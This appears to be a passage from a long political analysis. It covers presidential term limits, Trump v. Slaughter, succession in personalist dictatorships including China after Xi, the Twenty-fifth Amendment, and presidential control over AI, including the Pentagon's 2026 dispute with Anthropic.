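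There are also reasons to take Trump at his word. After losing in 2020 he pressed state officials and his own vice-president to overturn the result, and his false claims helped cause the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later pardoned roughly 1,500 people involved. Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University who has written about the vice-presidential route, told Weissert that Trump's contradictory statements would let him claim later that he had always meant to run, or that he had never meant to.

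Presidents in other countries often try to stay past their term limits. Mila Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), found that about a third of the presidents who had reached the end of their permitted terms since 2000 tried to remain in office. Most of them tried to amend the constitution, which Trump cannot realistically do. The attempts that failed usually did so because the public resisted, and rarely because a court blocked them.

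Public opinion would probably be a serious obstacle too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from April 2025, three-quarters of respondents said Trump should not run for a third term, including 53% of Republicans. By 19 October 2026, his approval rating in Ipsos polling had fallen to 31%. He would also be 82 at the start of a third term.

Trump is most likely joking about a third term, using the idea as a bargaining tool, or both. A serious attempt would need lawyers ready to defend it, state officials willing to put his name on the ballot and a party willing to nominate him. So far, the closest thing to preparation is Bannon's vague promises. The events of 2020 suggest that an attempt to interfere with the election of a successor is a more realistic danger than a Trump candidacy.

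### Control of officials

How long a president stays matters more if few people can refuse his orders while he is in office. The largest recent change in officials' ability to refuse concerns the president's power to dismiss them. It began at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and allowed a president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of the three grounds, but wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

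Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the same rule after Roosevelt fired a commissioner he disagreed with. On 29 June 2026 the justices overturned that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts' opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the sentence in the Constitution that vests "the executive Power" in a single president, who must also take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that a president needs officers to help him do this, and that he cannot answer for officers he is unable to dismiss. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, which Roberts considered plainly executive work. He concluded that Congress may not protect its commissioners from being fired by the president.

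The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling probably lets the president fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Trump had already dismissed dozens of such officials. They included Democratic members of the bodies that deal with job discrimination, unsafe products and the treatment of federal employees, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Presidents can also now leave the other party's seats empty, and only Republicans remain at the FTC.

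The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which sets interest rates, is an exception for now. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, and in her case he did claim cause. The justices ruled five to four on the same day that she could keep her post while her case continued. The administration had not let her answer the accusations, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' legal protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

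The time the case took also helped Trump. Lower courts ordered that Slaughter get her job back, but the Supreme Court suspended the order until it had decided the case, so she spent most of the fifteen months before the ruling out of office. The justices have made many such interim decisions on the emergency docket, also called the shadow docket, where they rule quickly, without full argument and often without giving reasons. Axios' *The Supreme Court hands Trump — and itself — more power* (2026) lists mass dismissals of federal workers, frozen foreign aid and immigration raids among the disputes handled this way. A president who acts first can benefit even if he later loses in court, because officials move on and programmes close while the case is pending.

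### The case for presidential control

Defenders of the ruling say it strengthens democracy because voters cannot get the policy changes they elected a president to make if unelected officials can refuse to carry them out. Roberts drew on Alexander Hamilton, who argued in the 1780s that several people sharing executive power could hide their mistakes and blame one another, whereas the public would always know whom to hold responsible for a single president's acts. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies were ever truly independent. He suggested that commissioners who do not fear the president often defer to members of Congress instead. Smith (2026), in an article also titled *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the power belongs to "any president", so a Democrat elected in 2028 could use it to remove Trump's appointees.

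Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, called the decision "grievously wrong". She argued that it turned a duty to carry out the laws into permission to defy them. The Constitution does not mention the dismissal of officials, apart from impeachment, and she thought the early evidence was far more mixed than Roberts did. She also asked why the Federal Reserve alone should be exempt from a rule that supposedly follows from the structure of the Constitution. This objection is strong because the Fed's governors regulate private banks as well as setting interest rates.

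The argument from accountability also depends on the president having something to fear from voters. In *Federalist* No. 72, one of the essays Roberts relied on, Hamilton defended letting presidents run for re-election without limit, partly because the hope of winning again would encourage them to behave well. The Twenty-second Amendment removed that incentive for every second-term president. Voters can still punish the president's party, but that constrains him only as far as he cares about the party or needs its votes.

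Smith's point does show that *Slaughter* strengthens the presidency, which is different from creating personalist rule. A president could use the power to build a disciplined government that carries out his campaign programme, or to demand loyalty to himself, and the law now gives commissioners no protection against such demands. Either way, key-person risk rises because more decisions now depend on what one officeholder wants.

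### Immunity, emergencies and the armed forces

Two years before *Slaughter*, the Court reduced a president's personal legal risk in *Trump v. United States* (July 2024). Six justices held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons or directing the Justice Department. For other official acts, former presidents have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that a trial would not interfere with the work of the executive branch. Private acts have no protection. The immunity does not cover people who carry out a president's orders, but the president can pardon them for federal crimes, so an official asked to break the law has less reason to worry about the consequences.

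But the Court has ruled against Trump on emergency powers. He had imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, and the Court rejected them by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (Bomboy 2026, *The Supreme Court in Review*). The justices also struck down his order ending automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. Roberts wrote the majority opinions in both cases and in Cook's.

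Critics on both sides have accused the Supreme Court of bias. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson complained in a dissent that Trump "always wins", while Trump called the justices who rejected his tariffs disloyal. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) describes the administration's victories as "significant, though not uniform". The majority has usually backed Trump's control over people inside the executive branch, but has been more willing to stop him when he claimed a power that the Constitution gives to Congress, such as taxing imports. One exception is a September 2025 emergency order that let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved.

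Trump has also sought more control over the permanent civil service. The law protects most of its roughly two million members from dismissal for political reasons. An executive order of January 2025 revived a plan from his first term to move officials who influence policy into a category without that protection. The government's personnel office estimated that this would affect about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the workforce. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may call into question older decisions on which civil service protections rest. It adds that the Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom a department head appointed.

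Presidents have always been able to remove senior military commanders. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his defence secretary replaced the services' top lawyers, who advise commanders on whether orders are legal. Forcing out officers to make room for loyal ones is one of the eight indicators of personalism in dictatorships. But Trump's dismissals were far fewer than Xi's, and the Senate must still confirm replacements for the most senior posts. The courts have also restricted where the president can send troops at home. When Trump tried to deploy several hundred troops in Illinois against the state government's wishes, a federal judge blocked him and the Supreme Court left her order in place, according to Fine Day Radio's *Supreme Court rules on dozens of Trump administration cases in first year*.

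### Parties that belong to their leader

Courts decide only the cases that people bring to them. Between elections, politicians in a president's own party are usually best placed to restrain him, because he needs their votes in the legislature. Using their index for democracies, Frantz and colleagues found that leaders with personalist parties, on average, go on to damage democracy.

Their explanation is that ambitious politicians in an established party expect to outlast the current leader. They have their own supporters and donors, and they would be hurt if the leader ruined the party's reputation. In a party that exists to serve one person, most politicians owe their seats to that person and would probably lose them if he lost power. They have little reason to block him when he attacks a court or an election authority, and few means of doing so. Ordinary supporters often take their cue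 from these politicians, so an attack looks normal to them when the politicians stay silent.

El Salvador shows how quickly this can happen. Nayib Bukele founded his own party, New Ideas, and won the presidency in 2019. The party won a large majority in the legislature in 2021, and on its first day the new legislature dismissed and replaced the judges of the constitutional court. The new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid it. He won easily in 2024, and the legislature abolished presidential term limits the following year.

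However, voters may turn to personalist leaders because their institutions are already failing, in which case the party would be partly a result of that failure. The index relies on leaders' earlier careers, which does not rule out such shared causes. Some leaders with strong personal followings have also met resistance. In 2010, Colombia's constitutional court blocked a referendum that Álvaro Uribe's supporters wanted to hold so that he could seek a third term, and he left office.

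The Republican Party is a mixed case by these measures. Trump did not create the party, which was more than 160 years old when he first won its nomination. But he had never held elected or appointed office and had risen outside the party organisation, both of which raise a leader's score. Many Republicans who opposed him have since retired or lost primaries to candidates he supported. The party could probably outlive him, whereas New Ideas might not outlive Bukele. But as long as his support decides primaries, Republican members of Congress have much the same reason to stay quiet.

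### Ratings of American democracy

Two groups of scholars publish well-known ratings of how far such changes have gone. V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts around the world to score hundreds of features of each country, such as the independence of judges and the freedom of the press. It combines their answers using a statistical model, similar to the one behind the personalism index, that adjusts for some experts marking more harshly than others. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States dropped during Trump's first term and partly recovered under Biden.

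Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks colleagues at universities across the country to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating was 67 after the November 2024 election and 55 in February 2025, the largest fall since the surveys began in 2017. The survey is quicker than V-Dem's and can show the effect of particular events, but it relies on the general impressions of people who mostly work in one country and tend to lean left.

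Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged expert ratings of this kind in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They found little evidence of worldwide democratic decline in things that can be counted, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and how often leaders evade term limits. They suggested that experts may have become gloomier because people around them were discussing democratic decline. V-Dem researchers replied that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss. Both points apply to the United States. A count of lost elections would indicate no problem after the 2026 midterms, but it would leave out *Slaughter* and the dismissal of military lawyers.

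### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress for the first time since 2023. Republicans had controlled both chambers for two years and done little to restrain Trump, and they lost seats in every part of the country. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) expects congressional investigations and hostile legislators to hamper the rest of his term. Democrats have promised to issue subpoenas, and the Associated Press reports that impeachment is an option. Trump said that he could work with them but might veto their bills. He has two years left in office under the current rules, and he told Politico that he did not want to spend "two years vetoing everything".

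The election result is the best evidence that the United States remains far from personalist rule. An unpopular president campaigned hard, his party lost badly, and the opposition will take over the committees that can demand documents from his officials. Xi faces no risk of such a defeat. The new majority will still struggle to take back powers the president has gained. Removing him would require 67 Senate votes, including at least 13 from Republicans if Democrats have 54 seats. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his *Slaughter* opinion that a law to shrink the agencies would probably need two-thirds of both houses, since few presidents would sign away their own power.

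The Senate can act alone by refusing to confirm Trump's nominees, but this works only where an agency cannot function with empty seats. Many agencies have no legal requirement for a quorum or a larger majority before they act, though the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could impose one. If the Senate refused to fill the vacancies at the FTC, the remaining Republicans could keep running it, and a bill to stop them would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

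## What happens when a personalist leader dies or leaves?

Donald Trump's term ends at noon on 20 January 2029, and his opponents and would-be successors can plan around that date. Xi Jinping's rule has no such date, so Chinese officials have to allow for him dying in office, falling ill or retiring whenever he chooses. When dictators have died in office, their regimes have usually survived, and China's probably would too. It is much harder to predict who would take over and who would give orders in the meantime.

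### The successor problem

A ruler who names an heir early creates a possible rival. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* describes how this could happen to Xi. Officials would start to court the heir, who would one day decide their careers, and anyone who wanted Xi gone would have an obvious replacement to rally behind. Allies Xi had passed over might turn against his choice. The heir might also hide his real views until he took office, and few people foresaw how Xi himself would govern.

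A ruler who names no successor avoids these dangers but invites a struggle after his death, and perhaps before it. McGregor and Blanchette, in *After Xi*, cite research by Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein, who found that succession rules protect dictators from coups. Ambitious officials have less reason to seize power if they can expect a turn at the top, which is harder to expect without an heir or a timetable.

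Most rulers put off naming a successor. Yuhua Wang found that fewer than half of 282 Chinese emperors named one, and most of those who did waited until their last years. About half of the 282 were murdered, overthrown, or forced to abdicate or kill themselves. In the eighteenth century, the Yongzheng emperor, whose brothers had fought over the succession, partly solved the problem by choosing an heir in secret and arranging for the name to be revealed only when he died. This kept courtiers from gathering around the heir while the emperor was alive, but it still depended on the survivors respecting his choice.

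Retiring is risky too. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans found that 41% of autocrats faced exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7% of democratic leaders. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to protect himself by handing the presidency to an ally, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 and keeping real power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of that post and had his former intelligence chief arrested. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) think this probably put Vladimir Putin off a similar arrangement that he had been considering.

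Family successions have worked in Syria and North Korea, but they can provoke the elite. Hosni Mubarak's plan to make his son Gamal president of Egypt helped set off the unrest that ended his rule in 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 when he seemed to be arranging for his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

### What happened when 79 dictators died

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They counted a regime as surviving if the same group stayed in power under the same basic rules. They compared these deaths with all the other ways in which autocrats lost power, such as coups, revolts, civil wars, foreign intervention and term limits. Their own summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, gives these results:

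| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |
| New dictatorship, where the regime fell | 70% | 54% |
| Democracy, where the regime fell | 30% | 46% |
| Leader's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |

The death of Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan in September 2016 was a typical case. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over. The elite instead settled on the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime carried on.

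Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain the pattern by the incentives of the ruler's surviving colleagues. A coup or revolt happens because somebody powerful wants change, whereas a ruler who stays in office until a natural death has colleagues who repeatedly chose to keep him. They would lose their privileges if the regime fell, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly.

But if this explanation is right, the table does not show that a leader's death makes a country more stable. Regimes whose leaders die in office were probably more stable to begin with. The comparison of coup rates is also partly circular, because a coup is one of the other ways a leader can lose power.

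The two researchers elsewhere give a survival rate of 92%. That figure also covers 79 deaths, but the period runs to 2014 and they set no time limit for survival, whereas the 87% figure counts only regimes still in place the following year. The gap is about four regimes. Most likely these survived the death itself and fell within the next year, although small changes to the list of cases could also explain the gap.

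About 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with firmer institutions. This difference is based on few cases, since only about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year. In Lyutova's interview *'A very grim portrait'*, Frantz put the survival rate for personalist regimes at roughly 80%.

Guinea has been an exception twice. Its first president, Sékou Touré, died in 1984 after a heart attack. Before his colleagues could settle the succession, the army seized power, disbanded the ruling party and abolished the constitution. The coup's leader, Lansana Conté, ruled until he died in 2008, and soldiers took over again within hours.

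A regime usually survives its leader's death, but under personalist rule a new leader can bring very different policies. The Soviet Union became less repressive after Stalin died, while Frantz thinks North Korea probably became more repressive under Kim Jong Un, who purged many officials after his father's death. *After Putin*, which covers rulers who left office after the Cold War, finds that repression tended to ease in the five years after a long-serving ruler left, especially a personalist one. Successors, such as Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, have often struggled to establish the same control.

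### After Mao and Deng

The Chinese Communist Party has twice survived the death of a dominant leader. Mao Zedong changed his choice of successor several times. Liu Shaoqi died in captivity in 1969 after Mao turned against him. Lin Biao died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country, after his son plotted to kill Mao. Mao then considered Wang Hongwen, and finally chose the little-known Hua Guofeng about five months before his death in September 1976.

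Within a month Hua and his allies had arrested the Gang of Four, a radical group that included Wang and Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. The unit that guarded the party's leaders helped carry out the arrests. But Hua had little support in the party or the army, and Deng Xiaoping outmanoeuvred him in barely two years. The regime survived, and under Deng it reversed much of Mao's economic policy.

Deng also removed two chosen successors, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, and Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. In 1989 Deng chose Jiang Zemin instead and gave up his last important post, the military chairmanship. When Deng died in 1997, Jiang had led the party for more than seven years, and no open power struggle followed.

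These two cases suggest that an heir needs years in office before the old leader dies. But Xi would find it hard to copy Deng, who kept his influence without holding high office because other leaders deferred to him personally. Asia Society observes that Xi has built up the formal powers of the general secretary and tried to stop retired leaders from interfering in politics. If he retired, his successor could use those powers and the limits on retired leaders against him.

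### How Xi's rule might end

In 2021, McGregor and Blanchette described four ways Xi's rule could end. One of them, an orderly handover at the 2022 party congress, did not happen. The others were retirement in 2027 or 2032, a leadership challenge or coup, and sudden death or incapacity.

Xi now looks very unlikely to retire in 2027. *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* (Czin, August 2025) forecast that he would stay on, and that the main question at the next congress would be whether he identified an heir. Czin described a credible heir as a civilian born in the 1960s or later who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and becomes a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. The military post matters because Hua, Hu Yaobang and Zhao all lacked standing with the army. Nobody now fits this description, and Xi has been the only civilian on the commission since he took charge of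 it in 2012.

The party has since announced that the congress will meet in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74. Xulio Ríos, a sinologist quoted by Infobae, expects Xi to remain but does not consider it certain. Ríos says Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, is worth watching, but stresses that no firm evidence points to him as the heir. Ding is 64 and the only Standing Committee member whom the old retirement rule would allow to stay in 2027. He used to be Xi's chief of staff but, unlike Xi and Hu Jintao before they became leader, he has never run a province.

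Chen Jining looked like another possible successor until November 2026. He was the party secretary of Shanghai, a post Jiang and Xi had both held, and in October 2025 the political scientist Daniel Mattingly called him "a potential successor" who might take over in 2032. On 24 November 2026, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) reported that he was suspected of severe violations of discipline and law.

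Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum*, argues that Chen's strong position may have been his greatest liability. That is plausible given the successor problem, but outsiders have no direct evidence of Xi's motive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China’s 2027 “Campaign” Season* (2026) treats the case as part of a wider discipline campaign. Chen was the fourth Politburo member to fall in about a year, and the other three were not likely heirs.

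Nine other Politburo members, including Ding, are young enough to stay in 2027 under the old rule. The youngest of them will be about 68 by 2032, so if Xi serves a full fourth term, his successor may have to come from a younger group. Xi has begun to promote younger officials. The Carnegie Endowment reports that 40% of the alternates who recently became full members of the Central Committee were born in the 1970s. Few outsiders know much about them, and past guesses about Xi's successor have proved unreliable. In 2017 a *Foreign Policy* article claimed that Xi had already chosen Chen Min'er, who has still not reached the Standing Committee.

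Xi may also stay beyond 2032. *After Putin* lists thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve of them ruled for at least another decade or died in office. Since the Cold War, half of the personalist rulers who were 65 or older and had held power for at least 20 years died in office. Xi will have held power for 20 years in late 2032.

A coup or an open challenge is hard to organise against a leader who controls the security services. Plotters need to sound out colleagues, any of whom might report them. At a formal meeting, nobody can know how many others would join a revolt until somebody starts one. Czin wrote in 2025 that the fall of Xi's oldest associates, including General Zhang Youxia, would be a better sign of danger to Xi than the fall of officials he had promoted more recently. Zhang fell five months later, but in October 2026 Czin still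 saw preparations for a fourth term for Xi.

### A sudden vacancy in Beijing

If Xi died suddenly, the Central Committee would have to elect a new general secretary from the Standing Committee. Asia Society points out a gap in the rules. The Politburo calls meetings of the Central Committee, but the general secretary calls meetings of the Politburo, and there would be no general secretary. Cai Qi, who runs the party's General Office and Secretariat, could argue that the Secretariat has the power to call the meeting. He would probably also be the first senior official to hear that Xi was ill or dead.

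On paper, a small group could then choose the new leader. A Politburo meeting needs 13 of the 24 members elected in 2022 to attend, and a Central Committee meeting needs 103 of the 205 full members, 52 of whom could approve the choice. In practice, the group would also need the support of the army, the police and state media. According to Asia Society's article, written before the 2024 American election, officials with ties to Xi's years in Fujian province were best placed to use force, partly because they probably included two members of the military commission, He Weidong and Miao Hua. Both have since fallen from power, so it is now much less clear whom the army would support.

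A long illness could be worse than a death. China's vice-president becomes state president if that post falls vacant, but can act for a living president only at the president's request, which an unconscious president could not make. The party has published no procedure for replacing an incapacitated general secretary or military chairman. Officials would also have to guess whether the leader would recover. Stalin took almost five days to die after his stroke in March 1953. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, cursed Stalin when Stalin's condition worsened, then knelt and kissed his hand when he seemed to improve.

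Earlier leaders' deaths suggest that the Chinese Communist Party would keep power through a succession crisis. China has a strong ruling party and no known recent coup attempt, and both factors lowered the risk of collapse in the study of 79 dictators. But Xi has weakened the party's habits of sharing power and replacing leaders, so the 6% collapse rate for institutionalised dictatorships may be too low for China.

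### The American rules

The United States has clear rules for most of these situations. Voters choose the next president on a fixed schedule, so an outgoing president does not need to appoint an heir and cannot easily prevent one from emerging. If a president dies, resigns or is removed through impeachment, the vice-president takes over at once, as has happened all eight times a president has died in office. Next in line are the speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore (usually the longest-serving senator of the majority party) and then the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so if Trump and Vice-President JD Vance both died after that, the presidency would probably pass to a Democrat.

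Presidents' illnesses have caused more trouble than their deaths. In 1881 James Garfield lived for 79 days after a gunman shot him, and nobody was sure whether the vice-president could act in his place. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, and his wife and doctor concealed how disabled he was. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, created a procedure for such cases. A president who expects to be unable to work can temporarily hand power to the vice-president by writing to the leaders of Congress. George W. Bush did this twice and Joe Biden once, each time before a colonoscopy.

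Section 4 of the amendment covers a president who cannot or will not admit to being incapacitated. Nobody has ever used it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet write to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to do the job. The vice-president immediately becomes acting president.
2. The president can write back that he is able to serve. He then regains his powers unless the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet repeat their claim within four days.
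3. If they repeat it, Congress has 21 days to decide, plus up to two days to assemble if it is not in session.
4. The vice-president remains in charge only if two-thirds of both houses agree that the president is unable to serve. Otherwise the president returns.

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment works well for a president in a coma, who cannot object, but is much weaker against one who insists that he is fine. The amendment does not define inability or require a medical examination. The vice-president has to take part, and may fear the president's supporters. Cabinet members owe their jobs to the president, who could dismiss them if he learned of the plan before they signed. Congress may by law give the cabinet's role to another body, but it has never done so, and Trump could veto a bill to create one.

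A president who contests the claim also needs few allies in Congress, since the support of 34 senators or 146 members of the House is enough to keep him in power. Impeachment is easier in one respect, because the House needs only a simple majority, although the Senate still needs two-thirds to convict. The amendment's wording also leaves some doubt about who is in charge during the four days after the president replies. The drafters meant the vice-president to stay in control, but a president could claim that his powers had already returned and start dismissing the cabinet.

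The high threshold prevents a vice-president and cabinet from removing a healthy president by calling him ill. Plotters in Moscow tried something similar in August 1991, when they announced on state radio that Mikhail Gorbachev's health prevented him from doing his job. The threshold also means that a president whose abilities decline slowly will probably stay until the term ends. Biden gave up his campaign for re-election in July 2024 amid doubts about his age, but remained president for another six months.

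### Who would control AI during a transition?

The Moscow plotters also cut the communications at Gorbachev's holiday home, including his link to the nuclear command system. He was still the lawful president, but for about three days he could not give orders. A leader could lose access to advanced AI in the same way, because that access would depend on devices, networks and staff that other people control.

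If the leader were ill, his closest aides might be able to use his access to AI systems. Personalist regimes sometimes hide a leader's condition. North Korea, for example, announced Kim Jong-il's death two days after it happened (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). During such a delay, aides who held a dead or unconscious leader's credentials could give AI systems orders in his name. A general who receives a strange order can ask to speak to the leader and refuse if nobody lets him, but an AI system that checks only the credentials would obey. In China, Cai Qi's control over information about Xi's health would be even more valuable if his office also managed Xi's access to AI.

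The United States already has a precedent for an ordinary handover. An outgoing president's nuclear codes stop working at noon on inauguration day, whether or not he accepts the election result. AI systems could follow the same rule, with access tied to the office rather than the person. A dispute under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment would be harder to handle, since a president and an acting president could give conflicting orders for up to 27 days. The acting president would have the better legal claim for most of that time, but the officers and engineers running the systems might have to decide whose orders to accept before any court had ruled.

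AI could also make an open power struggle more likely. In past successions, elites rallied round a new leader partly because none of them could govern without the others. A contender with sole access to advanced AI would need fewer allies and have less reason to compromise. None of the 79 dictators' colleagues had such access, so the 87% survival rate may overstate the safety of future successions. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring several officeholders to approve any major use of the systems, which would force rivals to keep bargaining. This requirement could leave a country unable to use its AI in an emergency if those officeholders disagreed about who was in charge.

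## Who would command advanced AI in each country?

Private companies build most of the leading AI models in both the United States and China, so a leader who wants to use one has to work through people he does not employ. Donald Trump can choose which models the armed forces use and for what purposes. But when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused his administration's terms in early 2026, he could not force it to accept them. Government lawyers then spent months defending his response in court. Xi Jinping has more ways to pressure a company, and no Chinese court could stop him. Both men depend on officials and engineers who understand the technology far better than they do.

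### What a president can order

The president commands the American armed forces through the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who passes orders to the commanders of forces around the world. A president needs no new law to have the armed forces use AI for planning, intelligence or choosing targets. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite it. A president has less freedom over surveillance, because the Constitution and several statutes restrict spying on Americans.

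Congress funds AI contracts, but the president's officials choose the suppliers and write most of the terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". In a June memo, the president pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect the most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

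Making an unwilling company cooperate is harder. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must renew periodically, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It clearly covers goods a company already sells, but it is much less clear that a president could use it to make a company retrain a model or drop its conditions of sale. Joe Biden used the act for a milder purpose in 2023, ordering developers to report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

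Emergency powers are also uncertain. A 1934 law lets a president who has proclaimed a war, or a threat of war, take over or close communications facilities, but Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, and it is unclear whether it covers data centres. In the best-known precedent, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. Truman could give the mills back, but a president who held an AI company's computers for eight weeks could copy its models, and a court order to return the computers would not undo the copying.

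Trump has no general power to stop a company from releasing a model, and a compulsory licence would need an act of Congress. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary review of the most advanced models. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but officials cannot use the review to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). On 29 September the heads of the main companies met Trump at the White House and signed an accord that Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

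### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these two prohibitions led to a crisis.

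In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, and a capable model could combine millions of these records into individual profiles.

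On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling a company too dangerous to use with declaring it essential.

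At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately. State Department staff received internal instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". On 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation.

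The speed is good evidence of how widely one person's decision can take effect within the executive branch. But the conflict had developed over months, and Trump's officials had done the negotiating and continued it afterwards. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

The government has a serious argument of principle. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that the president and the Pentagon control the armed forces, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Voters can remove a president's party from power but have no say over Amodei. Michael also said that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission if they needed an exception, which could be dangerous in the middle of an operation.

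Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a product for a certain purpose does not give a company command of the army. The phrase "all lawful uses" also constrains the government less than it appears to, because the president's lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a court may not learn of a secret programme for years. Congress had not set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons that resolved the dispute, though it would be reasonable to want Congress to set them rather than Trump or Amodei.

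### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. According to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation rested on a procurement statute for military systems and the other on a supply chain statute, which companies must challenge in an appeals court in Washington.

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

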